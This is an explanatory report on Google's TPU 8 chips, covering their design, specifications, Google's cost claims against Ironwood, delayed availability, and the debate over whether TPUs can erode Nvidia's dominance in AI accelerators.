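# TPU 8 and Google's challenge to Nvidia in AI chips

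## AI chips, Nvidia's position and Google's TPUs up to April 2026

The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for artificial intelligence (AI) calculations. Google has run its own services on TPUs since 2015 and has rented them to other companies since 2018. On 22 April 2026 it announced the eighth generation, with one chip for training AI models (TPU 8t) and another for running them (TPU 8i). By then, several leading AI developers, including some of Google's direct competitors, were committing to large amounts of TPU capacity. Investors and engineers began to argue over what this meant for Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing.

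### What an AI accelerator does

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies its input by a table of these weights, adds up the products and carries the result forward to the next table. Each calculation is simple, but there are trillions of them, and most don't depend on one another, so a machine can do them at the same time.

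An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred versatile cores, while an AI accelerator has many thousands of small units that multiply and add in parallel. These units usually work on numbers rounded to sixteen, eight or even four bits, because models tolerate the rounding and shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which began as chips for drawing video games and can still run many kinds of program. A TPU has no graphics hardware and does a narrower range of work.

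AI companies need accelerators for two jobs, training and inference, which make different demands on a chip. To train a model, the chips run a batch of text through it, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, work backwards through the layers to calculate a correction for each weight, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with another batch. Each chip handles only part of the work, so the chips have to combine their corrections before the next step can begin, and one slow link can leave thousands of them idle. Training also takes a lot of memory because the chips store a correction and some running averages alongside each weight. One common method uses about 16 bytes per weight in total, while a finished model can run with one or two.

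Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. Each chip of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and can read 7.37 terabytes a second from it. If a model fills that memory at one byte per weight and uses every weight for every token, reading the weights once takes about 26 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 38 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

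Ironwood can do about 4.6 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, or 120 trillion in the time it takes to read the model's weights once. Generating one token for one user needs only about 0.4 trillion, one multiplication and one addition for each of 192 billion weights, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Operators use more of it by serving many users in one batch, since the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. On these figures, it would take roughly 310 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. But each user's conversation needs its own memory, so the chip may run out of memory long before the batch reaches that size. A chip with more or faster memory can therefore be better for inference even if its arithmetic is no faster.

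The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators spread them over many. Because the chips then exchange partial results for every token, the links between them limit inference as well as training. Google addresses this with pods, groups of TPUs on a dedicated network that lets them work as one machine.

Buyers therefore compare whole systems at least as much as single chips. IDTechEx's *AI Chips for Data Centers and Cloud 2025-2035* (2025), a market study, lists the usual measures: time to train a model, tokens per second in inference, and operations per watt. Suppliers' sales also reflect the importance of memory and links. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, raised its revenue by 37% in 2025, to $61 billion, because of demand for HBM in AI servers. IDC (2025), also a market research firm, listed memory, high-speed interconnects and networking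 chips among the markets growing with AI data centers.

### How Nvidia came to lead

Nvidia was a gaming company in 2007, when it released CUDA, a platform that let programmers use a GPU for general-purpose calculation. At first, few people outside scientific computing had much use for it. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards and beat competing systems by a wide margin. Other researchers bought the same cards and wrote their software for CUDA. As later researchers built on that software, those who followed became a little more likely to choose Nvidia.

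The brokerage GO Markets thinks this accumulated software protects Nvidia more than its chips do, because a customer who leaves has to move code as well as change hardware. Nvidia also expanded into links between chips by buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020, and it now sells complete racks. The consultant Jonathan Goldberg charted revenue from all types of data center processors and found Nvidia in the lead after years of growth. He asked what its normal share would turn out to be.

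NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026. Data centers brought in $193.7 billion of that, up 68% from the year before. The company's gross margin was 71.1%, so its products cost about 29 cents to make for every dollar customers paid.

Nvidia's data center revenue includes networking equipment as well as accelerators. AllInvestView's *NVIDIA Corporation Earnings Recaps* (2026) puts networking revenue for the year at $31 billion, about a sixth of the data center total. Gartner, which counts only semiconductor revenue, puts Nvidia's at $125.7 billion for calendar 2025. That is about $90 billion less than the company's total revenue over almost the same twelve months, most likely because Nvidia sells so much besides chips. Even by Gartner's count, Nvidia was the world's largest chip vendor, with 15.8% of all semiconductor revenue and a lead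 of more than $50 billion over Samsung in second place.

Google is one of Nvidia's customers. It rents out Nvidia GPUs in its cloud alongside its own TPUs, and Nvidia named Google Cloud among the first companies due to deploy Vera Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell GPUs.

### Google's TPUs, 2015 to 2025

Google hired Amir Salek in 2013 to build up its in-house chip design. A team under the architect Norman Jouppi then took the first TPU from design to production in 15 months. The chip's core was a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers. The weights stay in place while the inputs move across the grid. Each cell multiplies, adds its product to the running sum from its neighbor, and passes the sum on until the finished total comes out at the edge. The chip does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle and seldom has to go back to memory for intermediate results, which saves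 time and electricity. Jouppi and his colleagues reported in 2017 that it ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day.

The first TPU could only do inference, and slow memory limited its performance. The second generation, in 2017, replaced ordinary memory with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and could handle floating-point numbers, which made it suitable for training. Google also began connecting the chips into pods.

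| Generation | Year | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips in largest pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | 8 GB | 34 | none |
| v2 | 2017 | 16 GB | 600 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 32 GB | 900 | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | 32 GB | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 95 GB | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 32 GB | 1,640 | 256 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 192 GB | 7,370 | 9,216 |

Google first let outsiders use its TPUs in February 2018, when it began renting them by the hour through its cloud service. For years afterwards, this was almost the only way to get access to the data center chips, whereas every large cloud company offered Nvidia's GPUs, and customers could also install servers containing them on their own premises. Google unveiled its Ironwood TPU in April 2025. A full Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 exaflops, or 42.5 billion billion eight-bit calculations a second.

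Google's main partner in making TPUs, up to and including the Ironwood generation, was Broadcom, an American chip company. Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a design that a factory can build, supplies some of the circuits that carry data on and off the chip, and manages production. Google therefore pays Broadcom for its TPUs, and the payments appear in Broadcom's revenue. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the chips, and it also makes Nvidia's GPUs.

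Jonathan Ross, one of the engineers who worked on the first TPU, left Google to found Groq, which makes inference chips. Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology, and its fiscal 2026 accounts show $13 billion in cash paid under Groq's name.

### How large Nvidia's share was

Analysts measure a supplier's share of the accelerator market by revenue, by number of chips shipped, or by computing capacity, which is the total calculations per second its chips can perform.

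The usual figure for Nvidia's share of the AI data center chip market at the time of the launch is 81%. GO Markets, a brokerage, credits this figure to IDC without naming an IDC publication. It describes its market breakdown as an estimate of accelerator revenue and warns that the figures depend heavily on method, so the 81% is best read as a secondhand estimate of revenue share, probably accurate to within several percentage points. IDC had called Nvidia dominant a year earlier, in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025), but that report counted the revenue of whole servers. GO Markets puts the share of AMD, the other large GPU maker, at between 4% and 10%, which would leave 9% to 15% for all other accelerators, including TPUs.

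Other estimates of Nvidia's share from around the same period range from the low eighties to the high nineties, mostly because the firms define the market differently. Futurum Group's *Q1 2025 Data Center Semiconductor Spot Check Report* gives Nvidia more than 90% of the GPU market, which excludes TPUs. It counts custom chips, which one company orders for its own needs, as a separate market, with Broadcom holding nearly 80%. Futurum Group put Nvidia's share of all data center AI chips at 85% in the last quarter of 2024. IDTechEx's *Scaling the Silicon* puts GPUs from all makers, including AMD, at 82% of AI chip revenue for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 85% for Nvidia alone. The news site TheCCPress reports 92% for 2025, and 98% for 2023 on a count of GPUs shipped. Because the estimates use different measures, comparing the 98% with the 81% could suggest a collapse in Nvidia's share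 that may not have happened.

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market varies by country and by how it is measured. In China, where US export controls kept out its best products, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards sold in 2025, or 55%, according to IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its worldwide share, measured by computing capacity, at about three-fifths in November 2026.

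TPUs are hard to measure in all three counts, because a chip that Google makes for itself may never appear as a sale. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each company has. For Nvidia, it divides reported revenue by estimated prices. For Google, it infers spending on TPUs from Broadcom's comments to investors and from press reports, then estimates what each chip cost. Epoch AI describes the uncertainty as often significant.

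Even a count that includes every TPU will tend to overstate Nvidia's share of computing capacity if it is measured in dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia and Google each put the same computing power into service in a year, at the same manufacturing cost. At Nvidia's fiscal 2026 margin, chips that cost $29 to make sell for $100. If Google gets its own chips at cost, it pays $29. Nvidia then has 78% of the market by revenue and 50% by computing capacity. The real gap is smaller because Broadcom takes a margin on TPUs, but a count in dollars still overstates Nvidia's share.

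### The question in dispute

When Google uses a TPU for its own search engine or its Gemini models, it avoids buying a GPU. Nvidia has faced this competition since 2015, but its sales still rose enormously. Supplying TPUs to other companies is a different kind of competition, because those companies might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agreed to take up to a million Ironwood chips before TPU 8 appeared, and around the launch Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, indicated that Google would start delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centers, as GO Markets reports.

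Nvidia could lose orders and still grow. If its share fell from 81% to 60% while the market doubled, its revenue would rise by almost half. It might also keep every customer but have to charge them less. "Dominance" can therefore refer to Nvidia's market share, its sales or the prices it can charge, and these need not move together. People who disagree about whether selling a better TPU, such as TPU 8, to outside customers reduces Nvidia's dominance often have different measures in mind.

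## What Google launched: TPU 8t, TPU 8i and two later versions

Google presented TPU 8t and TPU 8i on 22 April 2026 at Cloud Next, its yearly conference for cloud customers. On 9 November Google added TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, which put the same two chips into different systems.

### Why Google made two chips

Ironwood, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a single flagship, had to handle both training and inference. That required a compromise, because arithmetic units, on-chip memory and network links compete for the same silicon and electric power. Training benefits mostly from more arithmetic capacity, while inference depends mostly on memory and fast communication.

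Chips take so long to develop that Google had to guess at demand years ahead. In the launch post, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, says the company foresaw rising demand for inference several years ago. He says the rise of AI agents then settled the matter. An agent works through a task in many steps and calls a model at each one. When each step has to wait for the previous one, small delays add up and the user waits longer.

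The network was part of the problem. At the press briefing, Vahdat acknowledged that Google's usual way of connecting TPUs favored throughput (the amount of data a network moves per second), whereas "what you really care about in the age of agents is the latency" (the time one piece of data takes to arrive), according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). He traced the work on the two chips to discussions two years earlier with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about where the next bottlenecks would be. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called the split between training and inference chips a natural evolution. Amazon already had separate chips for the two jobs.

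Vahdat also points out that both chips can train models and serve users. But a customer who trains on 8i or serves users from 8t loses some efficiency.

### TPU 8t, the training chip

TPU 8t does most of its arithmetic in its matrix unit, a descendant of the multiplier grid in the first TPU. Between multiplications, a separate vector unit rescales numbers to keep them in range, turns scores into proportions, and rounds results to fewer bits. If the vector unit falls behind, the matrix unit sits idle. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), Google's technical account of the chips, reports that the company rebalanced the two units so that more of the vector work overlaps with multiplication.

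Other steps are lookups and involve hardly any arithmetic. A language model keeps a table with a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or piece of a word, and a system that recommends videos may have a row for every video and every user. To process a batch, the chips fetch scattered rows from a table that may be far too large for one chip's memory. Matrix units are no use for this, so TPU 8t has a separate processor for irregular reads, the SparseCore, as Ironwood did. The SparseCore also handles some of the exchanges between chips, especially when the data determines what a chip must fetch next.

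Four-bit arithmetic is new in this generation. A four-bit number can represent only sixteen values at most, but it takes half the space of an eight-bit number and halves the traffic to and from memory, which uses a lot of energy. Gupta and Mugazambi report that four-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix unit and that large models keep their accuracy. Short numbers are harder to use in training because a small correction to a weight can round to zero, so developers usually keep the most sensitive steps in longer formats. The speedup a customer gets in training will depend on how much of the run can use four-bit numbers.

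Within a pod, Google connects 8t chips in a 3D torus, as it did in earlier generations. Each chip links directly to its six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, and the last chip in every row links back to the first, so each row forms a ring. This suits the way chips combine their corrections at the end of a training step. Each chip cuts its corrections into pieces and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After a full trip around the ring, the sums are complete, and a second trip distributes them. Chips need to send data only to their direct neighbors, and all the links are in use at once.

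The largest 8t pod, which Google calls a superpod, has 9,600 chips. Each can do 12.6 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic:

9,600 × 12.6 petaflops = 120,960 petaflops, or about 121 exaflops

A superpod's 9,600 chips have 216 gigabytes of memory each, or about two petabytes in total. Vahdat says the superpod has nearly three times the compute of its predecessor, Ironwood, which matches the ratio of 121 exaflops to 42.5, or 2.85. But the 121 exaflops are for four-bit calculations and Ironwood's 42.5 are for eight-bit ones. If four-bit numbers double the speed of the matrix unit, an 8t chip does about 6.3 petaflops on eight-bit numbers and a superpod about 60 exaflops, which is 1.4 times an Ironwood pod. More than three quarters of the advertised gain would then come from using shorter numbers, and developers who can't train with them wouldn't get that part.

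Google developed the Virgo network for training runs too large for one superpod. Its switches have so many ports that two layers of them can connect the whole system, which reduces the number of switches data passes through. Virgo can join more than 134,000 chips, the equivalent of fourteen superpods, with a combined peak of about 1,700 exaflops. It is much slower than the links inside a superpod. According to ITPro, each chip's links carry 19.2 terabits a second within the superpod, 48 times the 400 gigabits a second of its connection to the outside. Developers therefore have to divide a training run so that constant exchanges stay inside each superpod and only occasional ones pass between superpods.

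Google's Pathways software can spread one training run beyond a single Virgo network, to more than a million TPUs in several data centers. Vahdat promises near-linear scaling for up to a million chips, meaning that twice as many chips do nearly twice the work. However, Vahdat, Gupta and Mugazambi don't name a training run of that size.

With so many chips, some are always failing. Vahdat gives a target of over 97% for "goodput", the share of time the machine spends on useful training rather than waiting for data, repairs or a restart from a saved copy. At exactly 97%, a 30-day run would lose about 22 hours. To reach the target, Google monitors the chips continuously, routes traffic around broken links without stopping the job, and swaps out failed hardware using optical switches, which redirect light between fibers. TPU 8t can also read training data from storage without going through the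 host, the ordinary processor that manages a group of accelerators. Google says storage access is ten times faster than on Ironwood.

### TPU 8i, the inference chip

TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM on the processor itself, three times as much as Ironwood. This memory is much faster than the HBM beside the chip, but it takes up so much silicon that designers can include only a little. Google sized it for the key-value cache, which stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token in the conversation so far. A language model reads the whole cache each time it generates another token, and in a long conversation this can take as long as reading the weights.

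How much of a cache fits in SRAM depends on the model. Suppose a model stores 50 kilobytes per token. One chip's SRAM would then hold about 7,700 tokens, or fewer than 6,000 words, if nothing else needed the space. A million-token conversation would take up 50 gigabytes, the SRAM of 130 chips. Vahdat writes that 8i keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". Gupta and Mugazambi more cautiously say it has room for a larger cache, which fits these figures better. Short conversations and caches spread over many chips will benefit most, while cache data that doesn't fit in SRAM will stay in HBM.

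Google also replaced Ironwood's four SparseCores with a single Collectives Acceleration Engine. A collective is an operation in which several processors pool their results. When a model is too large for one processor, each processor multiplies by its share of the weights and produces a partial sum. The partial sums must be added and the total sent back to every processor before the next layer can begin. This happens many times for each token, and the amounts of data are small, so most of the time is spent waiting. The engine adds and synchronizes the results in dedicated circuits while the chip's two main cores continue multiplying. Google claims that it cuts the on-chip delay of these operations by up to a factor of five.

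The biggest change is in how the chips connect. Google's new network, Boardfly, has three levels. Four chips share a board. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, with copper cables linking every board directly to every other. Up to 36 groups form a pod, with optical links connecting every group directly to every other. A full pod has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time; the other 128 are presumably spares. Each board has 16 external connections and uses 11 of them within its group. The remaining five per board give each group 40 optical links, enough to reach the 35 other groups.

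Gupta and Mugazambi compare the longest path between two chips in the two designs. A torus of 1,024 chips might measure 8 by 8 by 16. Because each row is a ring, a message never has to go more than halfway around it, in one direction or the other:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

The longest path in Boardfly is seven hops, down 56% from 16 in the torus. The post doesn't break down the seven hops, but the layout suggests that a message needs up to three to reach the chip in its own group that has the right optical link (across the board, over to another board, and across that one), one to reach the other group, and up to three more to reach its destination. The change also helps ordinary traffic, since the average path in that torus is about eight hops, longer than the longest path in Boardfly.

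This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, a design common among the largest language models. Many of their layers contain a large number of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have an enormous number of weights but use only a small fraction of them for any one token. But the experts sit on different chips, and nobody knows in advance which ones the next token will need. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and a torus is poorly suited to this because it directly links only neighboring chips.

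In a model with 60 such layers, each token's data travels out to the experts and back in every layer, making 120 consecutive trips. If every trip took the longest path, the data would make 1,920 hops in the torus and 840 in Boardfly for each token the model produced. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. Google says Boardfly lowers latency by up to 50% for workloads with heavy communication. That is slightly less than the 56% reduction in hops, as expected, since sending and receiving data also take time.

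Boardfly limits pod size because direct links between all the groups get harder to provide as the number of groups grows. An 8i pod is about a ninth the size of an Ironwood pod. A thousand chips are usually plenty for serving a model but may not be enough for training one, which is why Google kept the torus in 8t.

### The two specifications compared

The following figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi.

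| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Large-scale pre-training | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Network within a pod | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, up to 1,024 active |
| Special circuits | SparseCore, LLM Decoder Engine | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak speed (FP4) | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
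| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Host processor | Arm-based Axion | Arm-based Axion |

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Sampling means generating tokens. Developers now sample during training too, because they improve models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good attempts. Google therefore recommends 8i for much of the later training as well as for serving users. Axion is Google's general-purpose processor.

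TPU 8t can do 25% more arithmetic than TPU 8i, but 8i has a third more HBM and can read it 32% faster. TPU 8t also reads its memory more slowly than Ironwood, which reads 7,370 gigabytes a second. Slower memory matters less in training because batches are large, but it would probably have been unacceptable in a single chip designed for both training and inference.

For inference, TPU 8i's memory is only modestly faster than Ironwood's. Memory speed limits Ironwood to 38 tokens a second for a single user on a model with 192 gigabytes of weights. TPU 8i could reach about 45, an improvement of 17%, if the model still used one byte per weight. Any larger inference gain that Google claims has to come from storing numbers in fewer bits, larger batches, faster communication or cheaper hardware.

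heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) identifies the memory in both chips as HBM3e and reports that Broadcom helped design 8t, as it had earlier TPUs, while the Taiwanese company MediaTek apparently took the lead on 8i.

### Google's claims against Ironwood

Google says that, compared with Ironwood, TPU 8t does up to 2.7 times as much large-scale training per dollar, TPU 8i does up to 80% more inference per dollar, and both do up to twice as much work per watt.

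The cost of a fixed amount of work is one divided by the gain in performance per dollar.

| Claim | Work per dollar | Cost of the same work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on TPU 8t | up to 2.7 times | 1 ÷ 2.7 = 37% | up to 63% |
| Inference on TPU 8i | up to 1.8 times | 1 ÷ 1.8 = 56% | up to 44% |

An inference job that cost $1 million on Ironwood would thus cost about $556,000 on TPU 8i at best. Reports that TPU 8i cuts costs by 80% are based on a misreading of the claim. Costs would fall by 80%, to $200,000, only if the chip did five times as much work per dollar. Vahdat says businesses can serve "nearly twice the customer volume at the same cost", which matches a factor of 1.8.

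Gupta and Mugazambi qualify all three figures with "up to" and add that the inference gain applies particularly to large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly, the case for which Google designed Boardfly. In the launch post, Google omits that condition and simply states that TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar. Customers who use smaller models, or who run large batches overnight and don't mind delay, should expect a smaller gain.

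The training figure looks like a ratio of peak speeds. TPU 8t's 12.6 petaflops are 2.7 times Ironwood's 4.6, but this again compares four-bit arithmetic on the 8t with eight-bit arithmetic on Ironwood. Google doesn't explain how it arrived at 2.7, and the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the claim assumes that an 8t costs the same as an Ironwood chip and that the whole training run can use four-bit arithmetic. With eight-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain would be closer to 1.4 times and the saving about 27%.

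It's also unclear whether these dollars are what Google spends to build and run a chip or what a customer pays to rent one. If the gain is in Google's own costs, the company can pass it on in lower prices or keep it as profit.

Vahdat says electric power, like the supply of chips, limits today's data centers. An operator with a fixed grid connection can't simply install more hardware, but doubling the work done per watt would double what the same site can produce. That could be worth more to Google than the savings on electricity.

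### TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max

Google added two versions in November 2026, extending the line to customers with confidential information and to models with very long inputs. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, presented them as part of a growing business that now includes placing TPUs in customers' own data centers.

TPU 8tx is for confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, as *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* explains (Dotson, 2026). Someone who controls the machine might then be able to read it. This could expose a hospital's patient records, or the weights of an AI developer's model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

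In an 8tx system, protection starts in the host, an AMD EPYC processor. It keeps prompts, weights and intermediate results encrypted in its own memory and on their way to the TPU. The system checks a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. The TPU then calculates in hardware isolation. "Encrypted processing" is therefore a loose description, since isolation rather than encryption protects the data during the calculation itself.

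Google hasn't explained why it used AMD's processor instead of Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* offers a plausible reason: every confidential machine Google Cloud already supports runs on AMD or Intel processors, and Google's security staff have examined AMD's security firmware in depth. Google would have had to establish the same trust in an Axion equivalent from scratch. The choice will probably matter more as TPUs move into buildings Google doesn't run.

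TPU 8tx uses the training chip, 8t, as its accelerator but connects it through the Boardfly network. Google claims up to two times lower latency than with TPU 8t and almost no loss of performance from the security features. Since the accelerator is the same, the lower latency must come from the rest of the system, and probably mostly from the network. This is good evidence that Google's training and inference products differ as much in their networks as in their chips. Google recommends 8tx for inference and for small-scale training, such as adapting a model to a company's private records.

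TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips into one package. Google promises double the compute, SRAM and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates these as about 20.2 petaflops, 768 megabytes and 17.2 terabytes a second. Dotson reports that HBM capacity also doubles, which would mean 576 gigabytes, but Tom's Hardware lists the capacity as not stated.

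Two separate 8i chips have the same totals, but putting them close together in one package lets a model use both with less delay and fits twice as much silicon into the same rack. Google intends the package for very long context windows. A context window is the amount of text or other data a model can consider at once. Google's Gemini models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At the 50 kilobytes per token assumed above, one user with a full window would need 50 gigabytes for the cache alone. Ten such users would need more memory than a single 8i chip has.

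### When the chips became available

Vahdat promised in April that TPU 8t and 8i would be generally available "later this year". A product is generally available once any cloud customer can order it on normal terms. Before that, the maker may use it internally and give selected customers early access.

Google's executives soon described the chips as current products. On 22 July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, listed 8t and 8i among the accelerators Google offers. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reported on 29 October that Kurian had presented them as Google Cloud's new TPUs on the third-quarter earnings call. Neither executive gave a date for general availability.

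TPU 8t and 8i, the two chips announced in April, were apparently still not on general sale in early December 2026, which left Google a few weeks to release them by the end of the year as promised. Google has announced no later date. After the November announcement, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still marked both chips as "Coming soon", along with 8tx and 8i Max. Tom's Hardware gave the same status for all four on 12 November. The product page listed only Ironwood and its predecessor, Trillium, as generally available, and linked to prices only for those two.

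That is slightly slower than the previous launch. Google unveiled Ironwood in April 2025 and announced its general availability about seven months later, on 6 November (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*).

The November systems will probably arrive in 2027, though Google gave no shipping date for either, according to Tom's Hardware. The estimate is based on a ServeTheHome report, cited by TechRadar, that Google chose the AMD processor for TPU 8tx to fit a 2027 schedule for qualification, the testing a company does before it puts hardware into regular service. There is no similar evidence about timing for TPU 8i Max.

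Most customers therefore still can't rent a TPU 8 at a published price and compare the bill with Google's claims. The large AI developers that committed to TPU capacity relied on other grounds, such as private tests, experience with earlier generations, or the need for more computing power than Nvidia could supply.

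## The view that TPUs will take a large share of Nvidia's market

The best-known forecast that TPUs will take business from Nvidia came from Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson. In December 2025, several months before TPU 8, he estimated that TPUs could capture 20% of the AI market over a few years if Alphabet, Google's parent company, got serious about selling them. He said in an article carried by Fortune (2025) that TPUs are "a good way" for companies to diversify away from Nvidia, and that the chip business "could ultimately be worth more than Google Cloud".

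The new evidence for this view in launch week came from Google itself. Google had a chip designed for inference and claimed up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood, and Pichai indicated that some customers would get TPUs in their own data centers. The largest forecasts came later, between July and November 2026. By then Google had begun to record revenue from selling TPU systems, which made Alphabet "an emerging semiconductor vendor", according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

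### Why inference might favor TPUs

A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it, so inference makes up a larger share of the cost as use grows. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Google's Gemini models were processing 22 billion tokens a minute for customers who call them from their own software.

Most inference is repetitive, with a popular model running the same few operations day and night for months. *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张!* (2026), an account of Morgan Stanley research on the Chinese financial site 金融界, explains why this helps a specialized chip. The chip's designers can fit the number formats, memory and links to those operations, and steady heavy use spreads the chip's cost over more tokens. A GPU can run many other kinds of program, but a company that only wants to serve one stable model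 pays for flexibility it doesn't use.

It is harder to establish how much cheaper this makes a TPU. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Kurian told Goldman Sachs's 2026 technology conference that Google's gains in price-performance help distinguish it from other providers. But the gains he cited match Google's April figures comparing TPU 8 with Ironwood, its previous TPU, so they are not evidence of an advantage over Nvidia.

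TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and process at least as much data in the same time, according to the analyst Mandeep Singh in 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU一年扩容至四款，剑指英伟达！* (2026), published in November. If so, a buyer would get about 1.4 times the work for the same money (1 ÷ 0.7).

That gap may not last. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation could eliminate the TPU's price advantage, according to The Decoder. Nvidia could also close a 30% gap by cutting its prices, and with a gross margin of 71% it would still make a large profit. It has also begun to make specialized inference chips that use Groq's technology. This supports the idea that specialized designs are better for inference, but it also means Google won't be competing only with general-purpose GPUs.

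Even Morgan Stanley, as reported in 金融界, expects the training of the most advanced models, and any work whose methods change quickly, to stay mostly on GPUs while mature models run on specialized chips. The division is less firm than this suggests, since Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to The Decoder. Still, in Morgan Stanley's view, TPUs would take a large share of the market only if serving mature models becomes a large share of spending.

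### Why a few buyers could move the market

A rival could take a large share of Nvidia's market by winning over a few very large customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter. That is nearly three times Nvidia's total revenue for fiscal 2026. Reports emerged in late October that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs.

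Buyers of this size can also afford to adapt their software. The cost of moving code written for CUDA depends on how complicated the code is and hardly at all on how many chips will run it, but the savings grow with every chip. If TPUs are 30% cheaper, a company that would have spent $10 billion on GPUs saves $3 billion, enough to pay thousands of engineers, while one that would have spent $3 million saves $900,000, which might not pay for three engineers. Parekh reports that OpenAI has already advertised for an engineer to lead the optimization of its most advanced models for training and inference on TPUs.

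Moving to TPUs can be slow for a smaller customer such as the trading firm Jump Trading. Its chief technology officer, Alex Davies, told a reporter that the firm tried out TPUs for years before it signed a larger contract about a year ago. Jump now has thousands of TPUs but still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips, and Davies described the employees who really like TPUs as a small group.

The last step in the argument is that Google now sells to these buyers. It delivers TPU systems to customers' data centers, and Oracle plans to rent out TPU 8t and 8i in its own cloud from 2027.

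However, a company rich enough to rewrite its software for TPUs may also be rich enough to design its own chip. OpenAI has one with Broadcom, due for deployment by the end of 2026. Meta announced four in March, Microsoft has its Maia line, and Anthropic is working on its own. So Nvidia could lose a large share of the biggest buyers' spending without Google gaining most of it.

### The $900 billion figure

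Luria's 20% usually appears with a second number, $900 billion. D.A. Davidson published that number in September 2025 as an estimate of what the TPU business and Google DeepMind together could be worth if Alphabet spun them off, not as a forecast of sales. The firm had valued the two at $717 billion earlier that year, according to Invezz (2025). In December, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's AI Chips Are a Potential $900 Billion 'Secret Sauce'* (2025) described a new revenue stream that "could ultimately be worth almost a trillion dollars". A later article on the trading platform Webull gave $900 billion as the value of the chip business alone.

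A valuation is what investors would pay now for all of a business's future profits, so it is normally several times a year's sales. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026), a market study, forecasts that the market for AI processors and accelerators will pass $500 billion by 2028 and $800 billion in 2030. Annual TPU sales of $900 billion would exceed both figures. A 20% share of the market would be about $100 billion in 2028 and $160 billion in 2030.

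A $900 billion valuation would be 5.6 times yearly sales of $160 billion. That multiple would be easier to justify for a business with Nvidia's margins. Morgan Stanley assumes a gross margin of 30% on TPU systems, which would leave $48 billion a year before research, overheads and tax. The valuation would be almost 19 times that amount. To support it, either the margin would have to rise or DeepMind would have to account for a good part of the value.

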